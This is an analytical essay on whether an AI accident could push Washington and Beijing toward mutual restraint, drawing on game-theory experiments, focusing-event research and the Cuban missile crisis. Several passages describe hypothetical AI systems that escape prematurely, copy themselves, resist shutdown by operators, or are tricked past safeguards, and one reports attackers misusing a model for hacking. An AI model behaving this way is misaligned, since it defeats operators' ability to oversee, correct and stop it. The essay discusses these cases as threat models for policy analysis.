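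The first step must therefore involve enough sacrifice to deter a state that plans to cheat, without being too dangerous for an honest state. In Kydd's model, such a step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at first. After an AI accident, a joint statement of concern would probably involve too little sacrifice, and closing every advanced laboratory would be too risky. Pausing one large training run for three months while foreign inspectors watched might fall between the two.

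Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, play the game repeatedly with changing partners. The signals worked as Kydd expected. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperation revealed little about the player. Their share rose to nearly 85 per cent at the highest stakes. In the second round, pairs of benign players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

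But the signals were much less effective than the model predicts. When players started with one-in-three odds, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after intermediate stakes. Initial distrust mattered a great deal, although in theory it should only have made the first step smaller. Unlike these players, governments can talk to each other and send inspectors, but they also risk far more than a dollar. The result makes it doubtful that one well-chosen gesture by Washington or Beijing after an accident would be enough.

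### Why each must know that the other was convinced

Jervis advises a state that wants to reassure a rival to show both that it plans to cooperate and that it expects the rival to cooperate. A rival that doubts the second point will expect the state to race out of fear. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. How much common knowledge an accident creates depends on who sees it.

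A blackout across several countries comes closest to common knowledge, because Washington and Beijing both see it and each knows the other has seen it. But each still has to guess what the other concluded, and a government that was not convinced will race whatever the other does. Suppose the blackout raises C from 1 to 3 in both capitals. Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing was convinced, which is above the 48 per cent threshold for restraint. Beijing thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that Washington was convinced, so it races. If Washington knows about Beijing's doubts, it races too, although both governments want restraint.

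Now suppose the accident happens in a secret Chinese laboratory and Beijing hides it. Beijing is frightened, but it knows Washington has no reason to slow down, so it carries on racing. It could disclose the accident, but that would mean admitting a failure and revealing how advanced its programme was. Washington might also suspect a trick, since a state that wanted to race alone would benefit from scaring its rival into a pause. Beijing would be more convincing if it let American experts examine the system's records.

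American spies might discover the hidden accident, leaving Washington as alarmed as Beijing. Both governments now prefer mutual restraint, and Washington knows this. But Beijing believes that Washington has heard nothing and will keep racing, so it races too. Washington can predict this. To change Beijing's mind, Washington would have to reveal what it knows and perhaps expose its source. A routine channel for reporting incidents to each other could help governments avoid some of these traps, provided they used it to explain what they had concluded as well as what had happened.

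### How people behave in laboratory games

Experiments can test whether people become more careful when the danger grows. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won a prize of £2, which the players shared if they tied.

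A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a player's general appetite for gambling would affect the choice. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent.

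A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the idea that people race because they expect others to race, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and the effect narrowly missed significance in the statistical model registered in advance (p = 0.057). The evidence that players took more risks when they fell behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players chose Unsafe less often when they were ahead, but only after both players had chosen Safe, and this result was significant in only one of the two fullest models.

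The experiment is also weaker evidence about assurance games than it might seem. A player whose rival always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once. In a race of nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, doing so carried a 10 per cent risk of a setback in the most dangerous group and about 7 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Both risks were small compared with the benefit of winning the whole prize instead of half, so racing alone remained tempting at every level of danger, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI system out of control could harm both states.

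People respond to a danger they all share. *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski et al., 2008) reports an experiment in which students played in groups of six, with 40 euros each. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay 120 euros, half of its money, into a common fund. If it fell short, there was a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance that all its members would lose whatever they had kept. Of the ten groups at each risk level, none reached the target at 10 per cent, one did at 50 per cent, and five did at 90 per cent.

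When the chance of loss was 90 per cent, this was an assurance game. A player whose group paid its share kept 20 euros, while one whose group paid nothing could expect to keep 4. But nobody could reach the target alone, so a player who expected the others to fail did best to pay nothing. Half the groups failed, even though every member knew the risk and knew that the others knew it.

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups playing a game for money usually avoided a catastrophe when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. But when players knew only a range within which the danger threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. A player who knows the threshold can see that the group will fail without his share, but when the threshold is uncertain, his share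 only makes failure slightly less likely, so he is tempted to keep the money. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they found that groups often succeeded if the range was narrow enough.

The players in these climate games shared a danger, as states would, but none of them could win a race by leaving prevention to the others. Rival states would face that added temptation. They would also have to decide how much restraint was enough. An accident can prove that one system was dangerous and still leave both governments guessing how capable a system has to be before the danger begins.

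## What an accident must show before governments change course

The models described so far treat an accident as a simple rise in C, the perceived cost of catastrophe. In a real government, many officials and legislators must decide what an accident means while busy with other things, and lobbyists offer them competing explanations. Political scientists have studied for four decades why some disasters lead to new laws and others do not.

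### Focusing events and policy windows

John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy and published his conclusions in a 1984 book. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) summarises the book's central idea as solutions looking for suitable problems. Experts work on proposals for years, more or less independently of current events. People Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs then wait for a problem they can attach their favourite proposal to.

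Advocates of a policy change get their chance in a policy window, a short period when officials see a problem that demands attention, a workable proposal exists, and a leading politician will try to gather a majority for it. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as writing that those who miss it "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

A disaster that opens such a window is called a focusing event. Kingdon used the term loosely. Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates his definition. The event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, so a near-miss can qualify. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know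 in advance how much attention one will attract.

The attention an accident draws is not enough to produce a law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. American school shootings attract at least as much attention but seldom change policy, because each side of the gun debate promotes its own account of the problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) reports that most focusing events do change which issues dominate a field, but that interest groups then work to widen the issue or contain it. Well-organised groups already exist on both sides of the AI debate, so an AI accident could easily draw attention without changing policy, as most school shootings do.

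In a 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland calls his earlier view that events prompt learning about the "real" problem incomplete at best. He argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves. They also become symbols, and each group gives them the meaning that suits it.

The US response to COVID-19 shows that a government can act on an enormous scale after a disaster without addressing its cause. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven laws that Congress passed in response to the pandemic between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for economic relief, testing and care, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. None was meant to prevent another pandemic. The study covers only the first months, when Congress was still dealing with the emergency, but the public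 was most alarmed in those months.

### Eight conditions for an effective warning shot

In 2026, advocates of a halt to the development of more capable AI set out eight conditions that an event would have to meet to produce effective action. It must be likely enough to happen, and it must come while governments can still prevent something worse. It must be visceral, and sudden enough that people don't gradually get used to it. It must also be unexpected enough to make them re-examine their beliefs. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. It must produce a backlash against AI development rather than a demand for more AI. Finally, there must be a worked-out policy response with well-placed advocates.

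The table applies these conditions to two disasters that people often suggest as warning shots.

| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-driven attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Very plausible |
| Timely | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it stops a service people use every day |
| Sudden | Mostly | Doubtful, if attacks worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes, for the public | Only if unusually severe |
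| Attributed to AI | Probably not | Probably |
| Backlash against AI | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

An AI-assisted pandemic might not change governments' course, mainly because it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from and where the 1918 influenza began. Investigators would have to show that somebody made the pathogen and that AI gave important help. The pathogen might carry no trace of that help. An AI company's records could contain evidence of it, but the company might have deleted them or prefer not to disclose them. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a model that nobody monitors.

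Even a clear attribution might cause little backlash, because doctors and researchers would be using AI to fight the disease. Governments could reasonably conclude that they needed better AI to detect outbreaks and design vaccines. The emergency might also occupy them for a year or two while AI development continued much as before.

A pandemic may not count as sudden under Birkland's definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 did not meet most of that definition, because American officials had weeks of notice, they knew about the virus before the public did, and the harm was spread over the whole world.

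An attack on infrastructure would be easier to trace to AI. In the breach of Mexican government agencies, for example, the rapid changes in the attacker's code were a clear sign of an AI agent. But an attack has to disrupt ordinary life before most people care. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

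The likely response to such an attack is more AI. After Anthropic discovered in 2025 that attackers had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. The argument is sensible as computer security, but it makes an alarming event a reason to keep developing AI. If a hostile state was behind the attack, the public would direct most of its anger at that state.

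The people who proposed these conditions arrived at them by reasoning, not by systematically comparing past disasters, and they do not want governments to wait for a disaster. Some of the conditions may be too strict. Requiring a sudden shock assumes that repeated small attacks would make people indifferent, but DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change and that governments act after accumulating experience of a problem. Although much of the research on focusing events concerns disasters such as floods, whose causes are less disputed than those of an AI accident, a fifth attack on a water supply might still lead governments to change course when the first did not.

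Surprise can also make reform less likely, because the officials responsible can blame bad luck for an event that nobody could have foreseen. They would have fewer excuses for a disaster that experts had predicted for years, even though it would be less of a shock.

### Would a survivable disaster teach the wrong lesson?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that even a clear AI disaster would lead governments to restrict superintelligence. Their argument in the book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), has four steps:

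1. A superintelligence that threatened humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it.
2. A disaster that humanity survives will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.
3. People will draw a lesson about that weaker AI, or about whoever used it.
4. The disaster will therefore probably not lead to measures against superintelligence, unless people were already worried about it.

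The opening claim is close to true by definition if a superintelligence can outwit all of humanity. But the AI behind a survivable disaster need not be *much* weaker. AI systems have uneven abilities, and one might be brilliant at breaking into computers but bad at hiding or judging its chances. Companies also replace their models often, so a system with aims of its own might try to escape too early because its successor might not share those aims. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine a careful international project in which an AI improves faster than expected and nearly escapes. They accept that people might learn from such a near-miss, but they consider a world with that kind of project a fantasy.

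Some accidents would teach governments less than others about the danger of superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could respond that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had first tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick. Neither reply would work as well after an accident in which nobody intended harm and the system resisted its operators' attempts to stop it.

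In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent. They would raise their estimate only to 0.25 per cent if escalating incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than 10 billion dollars of damage, but to 1 per cent if an evaluation group found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A test result that harmed nobody would therefore persuade them more than a deadly disaster, which supports the view that what an accident reveals can matter more than how many people it kills. However, the sceptics may have expected such a disaster to provoke a response that made later catastrophe less likely, and people are often poor judges of how they would react.

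Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to bad behaviour in AI. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so early escape attempts will look feeble, and somewhat better ones will no longer be news. They contrast AI companies with NASA, which identified the probable causes of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 and changed its spacecraft. They say that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

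An accident that nobody can explain is harder to learn from, but it could also make it less convincing to say that fixing one fault is enough. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA could replace faulty parts and carry on. If a company cannot explain why its AI system attacked a power grid, it will struggle to prove that the next one is safe. A government would then have a better reason to demand a pause, unless it accepted retraining as a repair.

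Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical evidence is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts had warned about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or virulent. Afterwards, many people thought the virus might have escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unhindered around the world. They acknowledge that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it with public money.

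The example shows that uncertainty about a cause can prevent a response. It is weaker evidence for their claim that people will learn the wrong lesson from a weak AI, because a leak of a dangerous virus would have been direct evidence about dangerous viruses. After an AI accident, investigators might prove the cause, and people would then dispute whether it was relevant to stronger systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example that counters their own pessimism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. They suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough people in governments around the world were ready beforehand.

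If a government can use an attack to justify a war on an unrelated country, an accident does not have to be good evidence about superintelligence to lead to a ban. The outcome depends more on who has a plan and enough influence to carry it out. But the people with the best plan might want to race. An American official who already favours a crash programme could use the same accident to argue for one, and would not need Beijing's agreement to begin.

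The essay *Warning shots* is more hopeful. It argues that most people care about the danger but are not paying attention or don't understand it. It concludes that even less harmful events, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, can help, and that they might be sufficient if enough of them occur. People may well be paying too little attention, but school shootings have received plenty, and their example suggests that attention achieves little where organised groups disagree about the remedy.

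### The case for preparing a response

Preparing for an AI accident is most valuable when governments might or might not respond with restraint, because preparation could then influence their response. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue for such preparation in detail in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House. They think binding international rules for AI are close to impossible at present, but that a crisis could briefly make them possible.

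Under one proposal, governments would draft treaties now, including "red lines" that define unacceptable risks. They would give their AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency, and engineers would develop reliable ways to shut models down. Officials and experts in rival countries would set up private channels to use during a crisis.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. The Financial Stability Board, which now monitors the world's financial system, replaced an earlier forum. It also helped that the major economies all had failing banks at the same time and that officials understood how the trouble was spreading from one bank to another. An AI accident might hurt only one country and leave experts arguing about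 the cause. Banking also offers no decisive advantage to the country that regulates least, so the comparison probably makes agreement on AI look easier than it would be.

A draft can be useful even without a disaster. Chatham House gives the example of an American-led amendment to the ozone treaty, dealing with gases called hydrofluorocarbons, that was fully drafted years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Having the text ready made agreement faster once governments wanted it.

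Negotiators could also settle in advance how much restraint each side owes. Barrett and Dannenberg's players cooperated far better when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Negotiators could, for example, write a limit on the computing power used to train a model into a draft, so that each government would know what the other had promised. The governments still would not know where the danger began, but they would not have to argue about a number during an emergency.

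A plan can be wrong, however. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* describes how France responded to a loud warning by stepping up work on the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along the German border. The line, finished in 1938, was designed for an infantry assault like those of the First World War, and in 1940 German motorised forces went around it through the Ardennes. A treaty that limited only very large training runs would likewise fail to cover a small, widely copied model.

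This supports preparing several options and keeping them up to date. But Chatham House says negotiators must settle the scope and purpose of an off-the-shelf agreement beforehand, or they would have to start again after the crisis. The more precisely they define its scope and purpose, the more the agreement depends on their having predicted the right disaster.

There is little direct evidence yet that such planning works for AI. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo from early 2026, urges people to plan in detail for a moment when AI policy suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world. It reports that some people found such planning very helpful when they responded to the Hugging Face incident. This evidence is second-hand, comes from a supporter of the idea, and concerns how well people coped, not whether any government changed its policy.

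### What a second state adds

The eight conditions describe what would make one country restrain its own AI industry. For mutual restraint, an accident has to meet them in two countries at about the same time. Suppose, hypothetically, that an accident has a 40 per cent chance of creating an opportunity for restraint in Washington and the same chance in Beijing. If the two chances are independent, the chance of both is only 16 per cent. A disaster that hurt both countries would make the opportunities more likely to arise together, but the chance of both could not exceed 40 per cent. Even then, the American opportunity might pass before the Chinese government had finished its own investigation.

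Countries can also draw different conclusions from the same accident. Birkland notes that the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan revived debates about nuclear power in Europe and the United States, which reached different conclusions. Unlike those countries, which were not rivals in a nuclear race, Washington and Beijing would also be tempted to treat an AI accident as proof of the other's recklessness.

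Accidents also reach leaders differently in an autocracy. Herweg and colleagues, who draw partly on research about China, note that a government that controls the media can censor or ignore news of a focusing event. Journalists and academics are less able to force an issue onto the agenda, so warnings have to come from officials or people close to the leader. Those officials may hide a problem that their government's policies caused because they fear punishment. Herweg and colleagues therefore offer a hypothesis for others to test, that officials will raise a problem more readily if government policy did not cause it.

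If they are right, Chinese officials would find it easier to report an accident in an American laboratory than one in a Chinese state project, which they would have more reason to hide. But Chinese leaders would learn less about their own programme from an American accident and have less reason to doubt their own controls. Centralised power could also make restraint easier, since a leader who was convinced could order it without first winning over a legislature and a hostile industry.

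If only one country has a backlash, its government will face the familiar objection that slowing down alone gives its rival the lead. The response each government has ready is also likely to be a domestic law, which cannot bind the other country. Wilkinson and colleagues think two obstacles currently prevent an agreement between the United States and China. The American government prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. An accident might weaken the American objection but would do less to weaken the Chinese one, because a frightened government still has secrets to protect. Engineers would need to have developed a less intrusive way to check compliance before the accident.

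## What the Cuban missile crisis changed between Washington and Moscow

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that neither wanted, and the leaders of both countries knew it. Few AI accidents would frighten two rivals so equally. If shared fear were enough to make rivals hold back, it should have done so after this crisis. The two governments reached several agreements afterwards, but they also kept building missiles.

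### How close they came

The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of American cities. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade. On October 22 Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine to avoid the legal implications of a state of war. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and secretly promised to remove American Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

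On October 27, the most dangerous day of the crisis, a Soviet air-defence crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Local commanders had given the order without asking Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb the site responsible for any such attack, but Kennedy chose to wait. Bombing the missile sites would have been more dangerous than its supporters realised. The Belfer Center at Harvard reports that American spy planes had found only five of the six launch positions, so Soviet crews could have fired back from the sixth. American intelligence also never detected the nuclear warheads, which were in Cuba from October 4 to December 1, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA map, “Reconnaissance Objectives in Cuba”* (2022).

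That night the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, had to surface to charge its batteries while American ships and aircraft were hunting it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, low-flying planes and bursts of gunfire. According to a reconstruction by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, he thought war had started, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called the captain back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer.

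Much of this comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and told the story in 2012. Three members of B-59's crew also said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov, who did see it, described in 1997 a captain blinded by the lights who might have dived and treated the encounter as war, but he mentioned neither a nuclear order nor his own part in calming things down. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Savitsky gave the order, but nobody can say how close the crew came to firing.

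Neither government could learn from the incident at the time, because the Americans did not know about it and the submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted for their debriefing in Moscow in January 1963. The commanders instead stressed that the American anti-submarine forces were "a hundred times stronger than ours in their combat capabilities". If they kept to the draft, Soviet leaders heard about the weakness that had exposed the submarines but not that one submarine had nearly used the weapon. Engineers who almost lost control of a military AI system might give their minister a similar report, and he would conclude that he needed a better system.

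### What the two governments agreed

The hotline was the most direct result. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to encode, send and translate, and on October 28 Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. Officials had discussed better communications before, but the crisis made the need urgent, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. But the link required neither side to give up any weapons, and a government determined to win the arms race would have wanted it as much as one that hoped to end it.

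The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on August 5, 1963, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. It is harder to credit to the crisis, because talks on a test ban had begun in 1958. Washington and Moscow suspended testing that year, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet tests included a 50-megaton bomb, which ADST (2016), an oral history association for American diplomats, lists among the events that increased concern about testing. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* attributes the treaty mainly to public fear of radioactive fallout. On that account, people were reacting to harm from years of testing, and the near-miss over Cuba was at most an additional reason.

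The timing suggests that the crisis did matter. In August 1962, two months before it, the United States and Britain offered a treaty that covered the same three environments, and the Soviet Union turned it down. A year later it accepted much the same terms. But the Soviet Union's quarrel with China had also become an open split in the summer of 1963, which gave Khrushchev another reason to improve relations with the West. In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis on whether Khrushchev changed his beliefs, Weil (2011) considers the quarrel, the nuclear balance and Soviet domestic politics as rival explanations. The crisis probably brought forward an agreement that already had a draft text and public support, much as Birkland would expect of a focusing event.

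The crisis did not settle the dispute that had blocked a complete ban on nuclear tests. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a once-secret history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that went online in 2025, explains that American officials could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake by seismic signals, so they wanted to inspect a limited number of suspicious sites in the Soviet Union each year. Soviet officials replied that each country could detect tests well enough from its own territory. By early 1963 Khrushchev would accept two or three inspections a year, but Washington wanted seven, and the two governments could not agree on a number.

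The negotiators still could not agree on verification when they met in Moscow on July 15, 1963, but they finished the treaty in less than a month, according to the Nuclear Museum. They left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspectors. *Arms Control* describes a halt in testing from 1985 to 1987, more than twenty years later, during which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev finally let American scientists bring seismic equipment close to Soviet nuclear sites. Frightened governments may likewise sign an AI agreement that covers only what they can check from outside.

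The treaty's exception for underground tests allowed the arms race to continue. In its introduction to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, the National Security Archive argues that the treaty made it easier to develop new weapons because underground testing became routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that the treaty hardly limited the superpowers, but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty therefore burdened countries that had yet to develop a bomb more than the two that led the race.

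The goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons also predated the crisis, though the crisis may have made it seem more pressing. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) uses declassified documents to show that American officials had considered a complete test ban vital to stopping the spread since Eisenhower's presidency, which ended in January 1961.

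The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did deal with the two arsenals, but they began only in 1969 and produced their first agreements in 1972. By then Kennedy was dead, Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power, and the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. A country that is far behind has little reason to freeze missile numbers, so Soviet parity explains the timing of SALT better than memories of Cuba.

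### The missile build-up

In October 1962 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach another continent from a launcher on land. RussianSpaceWeb, a website on Soviet rocket history, lists six large and vulnerable launch pads for the R-7 missile and about 20 launchers for the newer R-16. The later figures in the table are rounded Western estimates, which vary somewhat between sources. They leave out bombers and missiles on submarines.

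| ICBM launchers | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1968 | 1970 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 200 | 800 | 900 | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| **Soviet Union** | 26 | 200 | 300 | 900 | 1,300 | 1,500 |

The American force grew about fourfold in the two years after the crisis, mostly because of decisions made before it. Minuteman missiles made up most of the new force, and the first of them went on alert during the crisis. The Soviet force grew fastest between 1966 and 1970. A state needs several years to design a missile and dig its silos, so a decision made soon after the crisis would have produced new missiles at about that time.

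A famous remark by Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, supports this reading. Kuznetsov went to the United States to settle the details of the withdrawal with John McCloy, Kennedy's negotiator. The Wilson Center has published Soviet diplomatic records that include Kuznetsov's reports on these talks. According to American accounts, he told McCloy that the Soviet Union would keep its word but would never let the Americans do this to it again. One diplomat's remark, as recalled by the other side, is weak evidence of what his government had decided, but it fits what the government then did.

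Part of the build-up would have happened anyway. RussianSpaceWeb explains that Khrushchev had concluded in the 1950s that he could not match American air power and had put his hopes in missiles, which turned out to be slow and expensive to develop. Soviet commanders already knew in 1962 that they were far behind, and the government approved the heavy R-36 missile that spring, before the crisis. It approved the lighter UR-100, which later made up most of the Soviet force, in March 1963. By then, five months had passed since both the crisis and the start of American deployment of Minuteman, a light missile that could be built in large numbers. The Soviet Union would therefore have had a motive to build the UR-100 even without the crisis.

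The crisis, then, probably increased the scale and urgency of a Soviet build-up that would have happened in some form anyway. The humiliation had a clear military explanation, since Khrushchev had backed down when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles and controlled the seas around Cuba. A Soviet planner could reasonably conclude that more missiles would make his country safer.

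The table also shows that the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 while the Soviet Union continued. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts a similar pattern, in which the frontrunner has enough of a lead to pause while the laggard races on. But the American pause was partial, because from 1970 the United States fitted some of its missiles with several warheads each.

### Why a near-miss can be reassuring

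In the United States, where the public and most officials thought that Kennedy had won, the crisis could just as easily make people less cautious. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near-miss or failure. The participants rated him about as highly after a near-miss, when he had merely been lucky, as after a success. They rated him differently after a failure.

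In a second set of studies, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to risk damaging its wheels. According to the paper's electronic companion, both groups received the same failure data, but one also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, although they did not necessarily think the probability of failure was lower. If officials react the same way, a minister could quote an alarming estimate of the danger from AI and still act as though the last near-miss had shown that his country could cope.

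A near-miss does not always make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when near-misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using hazards such as hurricanes and storms at oil rigs. As AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for industrial safety specialists, explains, people can see a near-miss as "resilient", meaning good preparation prevented the accident, or as "vulnerable", meaning luck did. The resilient version makes people take far fewer precautions, while people who hear the vulnerable version take only about as many as people who have heard of no near-miss.

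This is discouraging for anyone hoping that an AI near-miss will slow the race, since even the right interpretation seems only to prevent complacency. But the participants in the experiments were individuals judging a hypothetical danger, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev had spent days expecting a nuclear war, and both wanted better communications afterwards. A small AI incident that officials read about in a briefing resembles the experiments more than the missile crisis did.

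Tinsley and colleagues define a near-miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute heroic efforts to avert a disaster. The missile crisis involved both. Kennedy chose not to retaliate for the U-2, while the blocked stairway on B-59 was pure chance. Arkhipov's intervention was partly each, because he kept his head but happened to be on that submarine and not on one of the other three. The lesson people draw depends on which of these events they know about, and for decades the public knew about Kennedy's choices but not about the stairway.

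### The secret trade and the lesson of firmness

Kennedy had promised to remove the Jupiter missiles, as Khrushchev wanted, but his administration hid the promise from the public and let people believe that Khrushchev had simply given in. As *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* recounts, early books described a heroic president who made the Soviets back down, and this image has survived. Former officials who wrote about the crisis from the 1970s onwards did less to polish Kennedy's legacy, but still claimed victory. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, admitted in 1988 that secrecy about the trade had misled colleagues, allies and later governments into thinking that standing firm had been enough.

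A president who studied the false version would learn to refuse concessions in the next crisis and wait for the other side to retreat. The true version would have taught him to look for a private bargain. If leaders on both sides learned to wait, neither would back down, and they would be in a game of chicken headed for mutual escalation, the worst outcome for both. Secrecy probably made the bargain possible, since Kennedy would have had trouble defending it at home and to his allies, but it also made the next crisis more dangerous. If Washington and Beijing ended an AI crisis through a secret deal, each might likewise tell its own public that toughness had worked.

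Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came to emphasise luck. After a 2002 conference in Havana, where former participants discussed newly released documents, he said of the crisis, "We're damn lucky to be here", the Arms Control Association reports. In *Luck in War*, Hatfield contrasts his view with that of Donald Rumsfeld, a later defence secretary, who said that resolve and courage, not luck, had won the Cold War. The two men were talking about somewhat different things, since a country could win the Cold War through resolve and still have survived the missile crisis by luck.

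In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that people are overconfident that nuclear crises can be controlled because they have failed to learn from past ones. He disputes the common assumption that the mere presence of nuclear weapons frightens leaders into caution. His main case is France, where he found some of the sources of overconfidence to be especially acute, though France was not one of the two governments managing the Cuban missile crisis. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he adds that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck in avoiding nuclear war, but scholars have not accounted for it.

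Good design may partly explain what looks like luck, because Savitsky's order had to pass through other people, each of whom had a chance to stop it. But nobody had tested how reliably they would do so, and a single success is little evidence of reliability. Similarly, if operators stopped a runaway AI system just in time, only a careful investigation would show whether the safeguards or an accidental delay had saved them.

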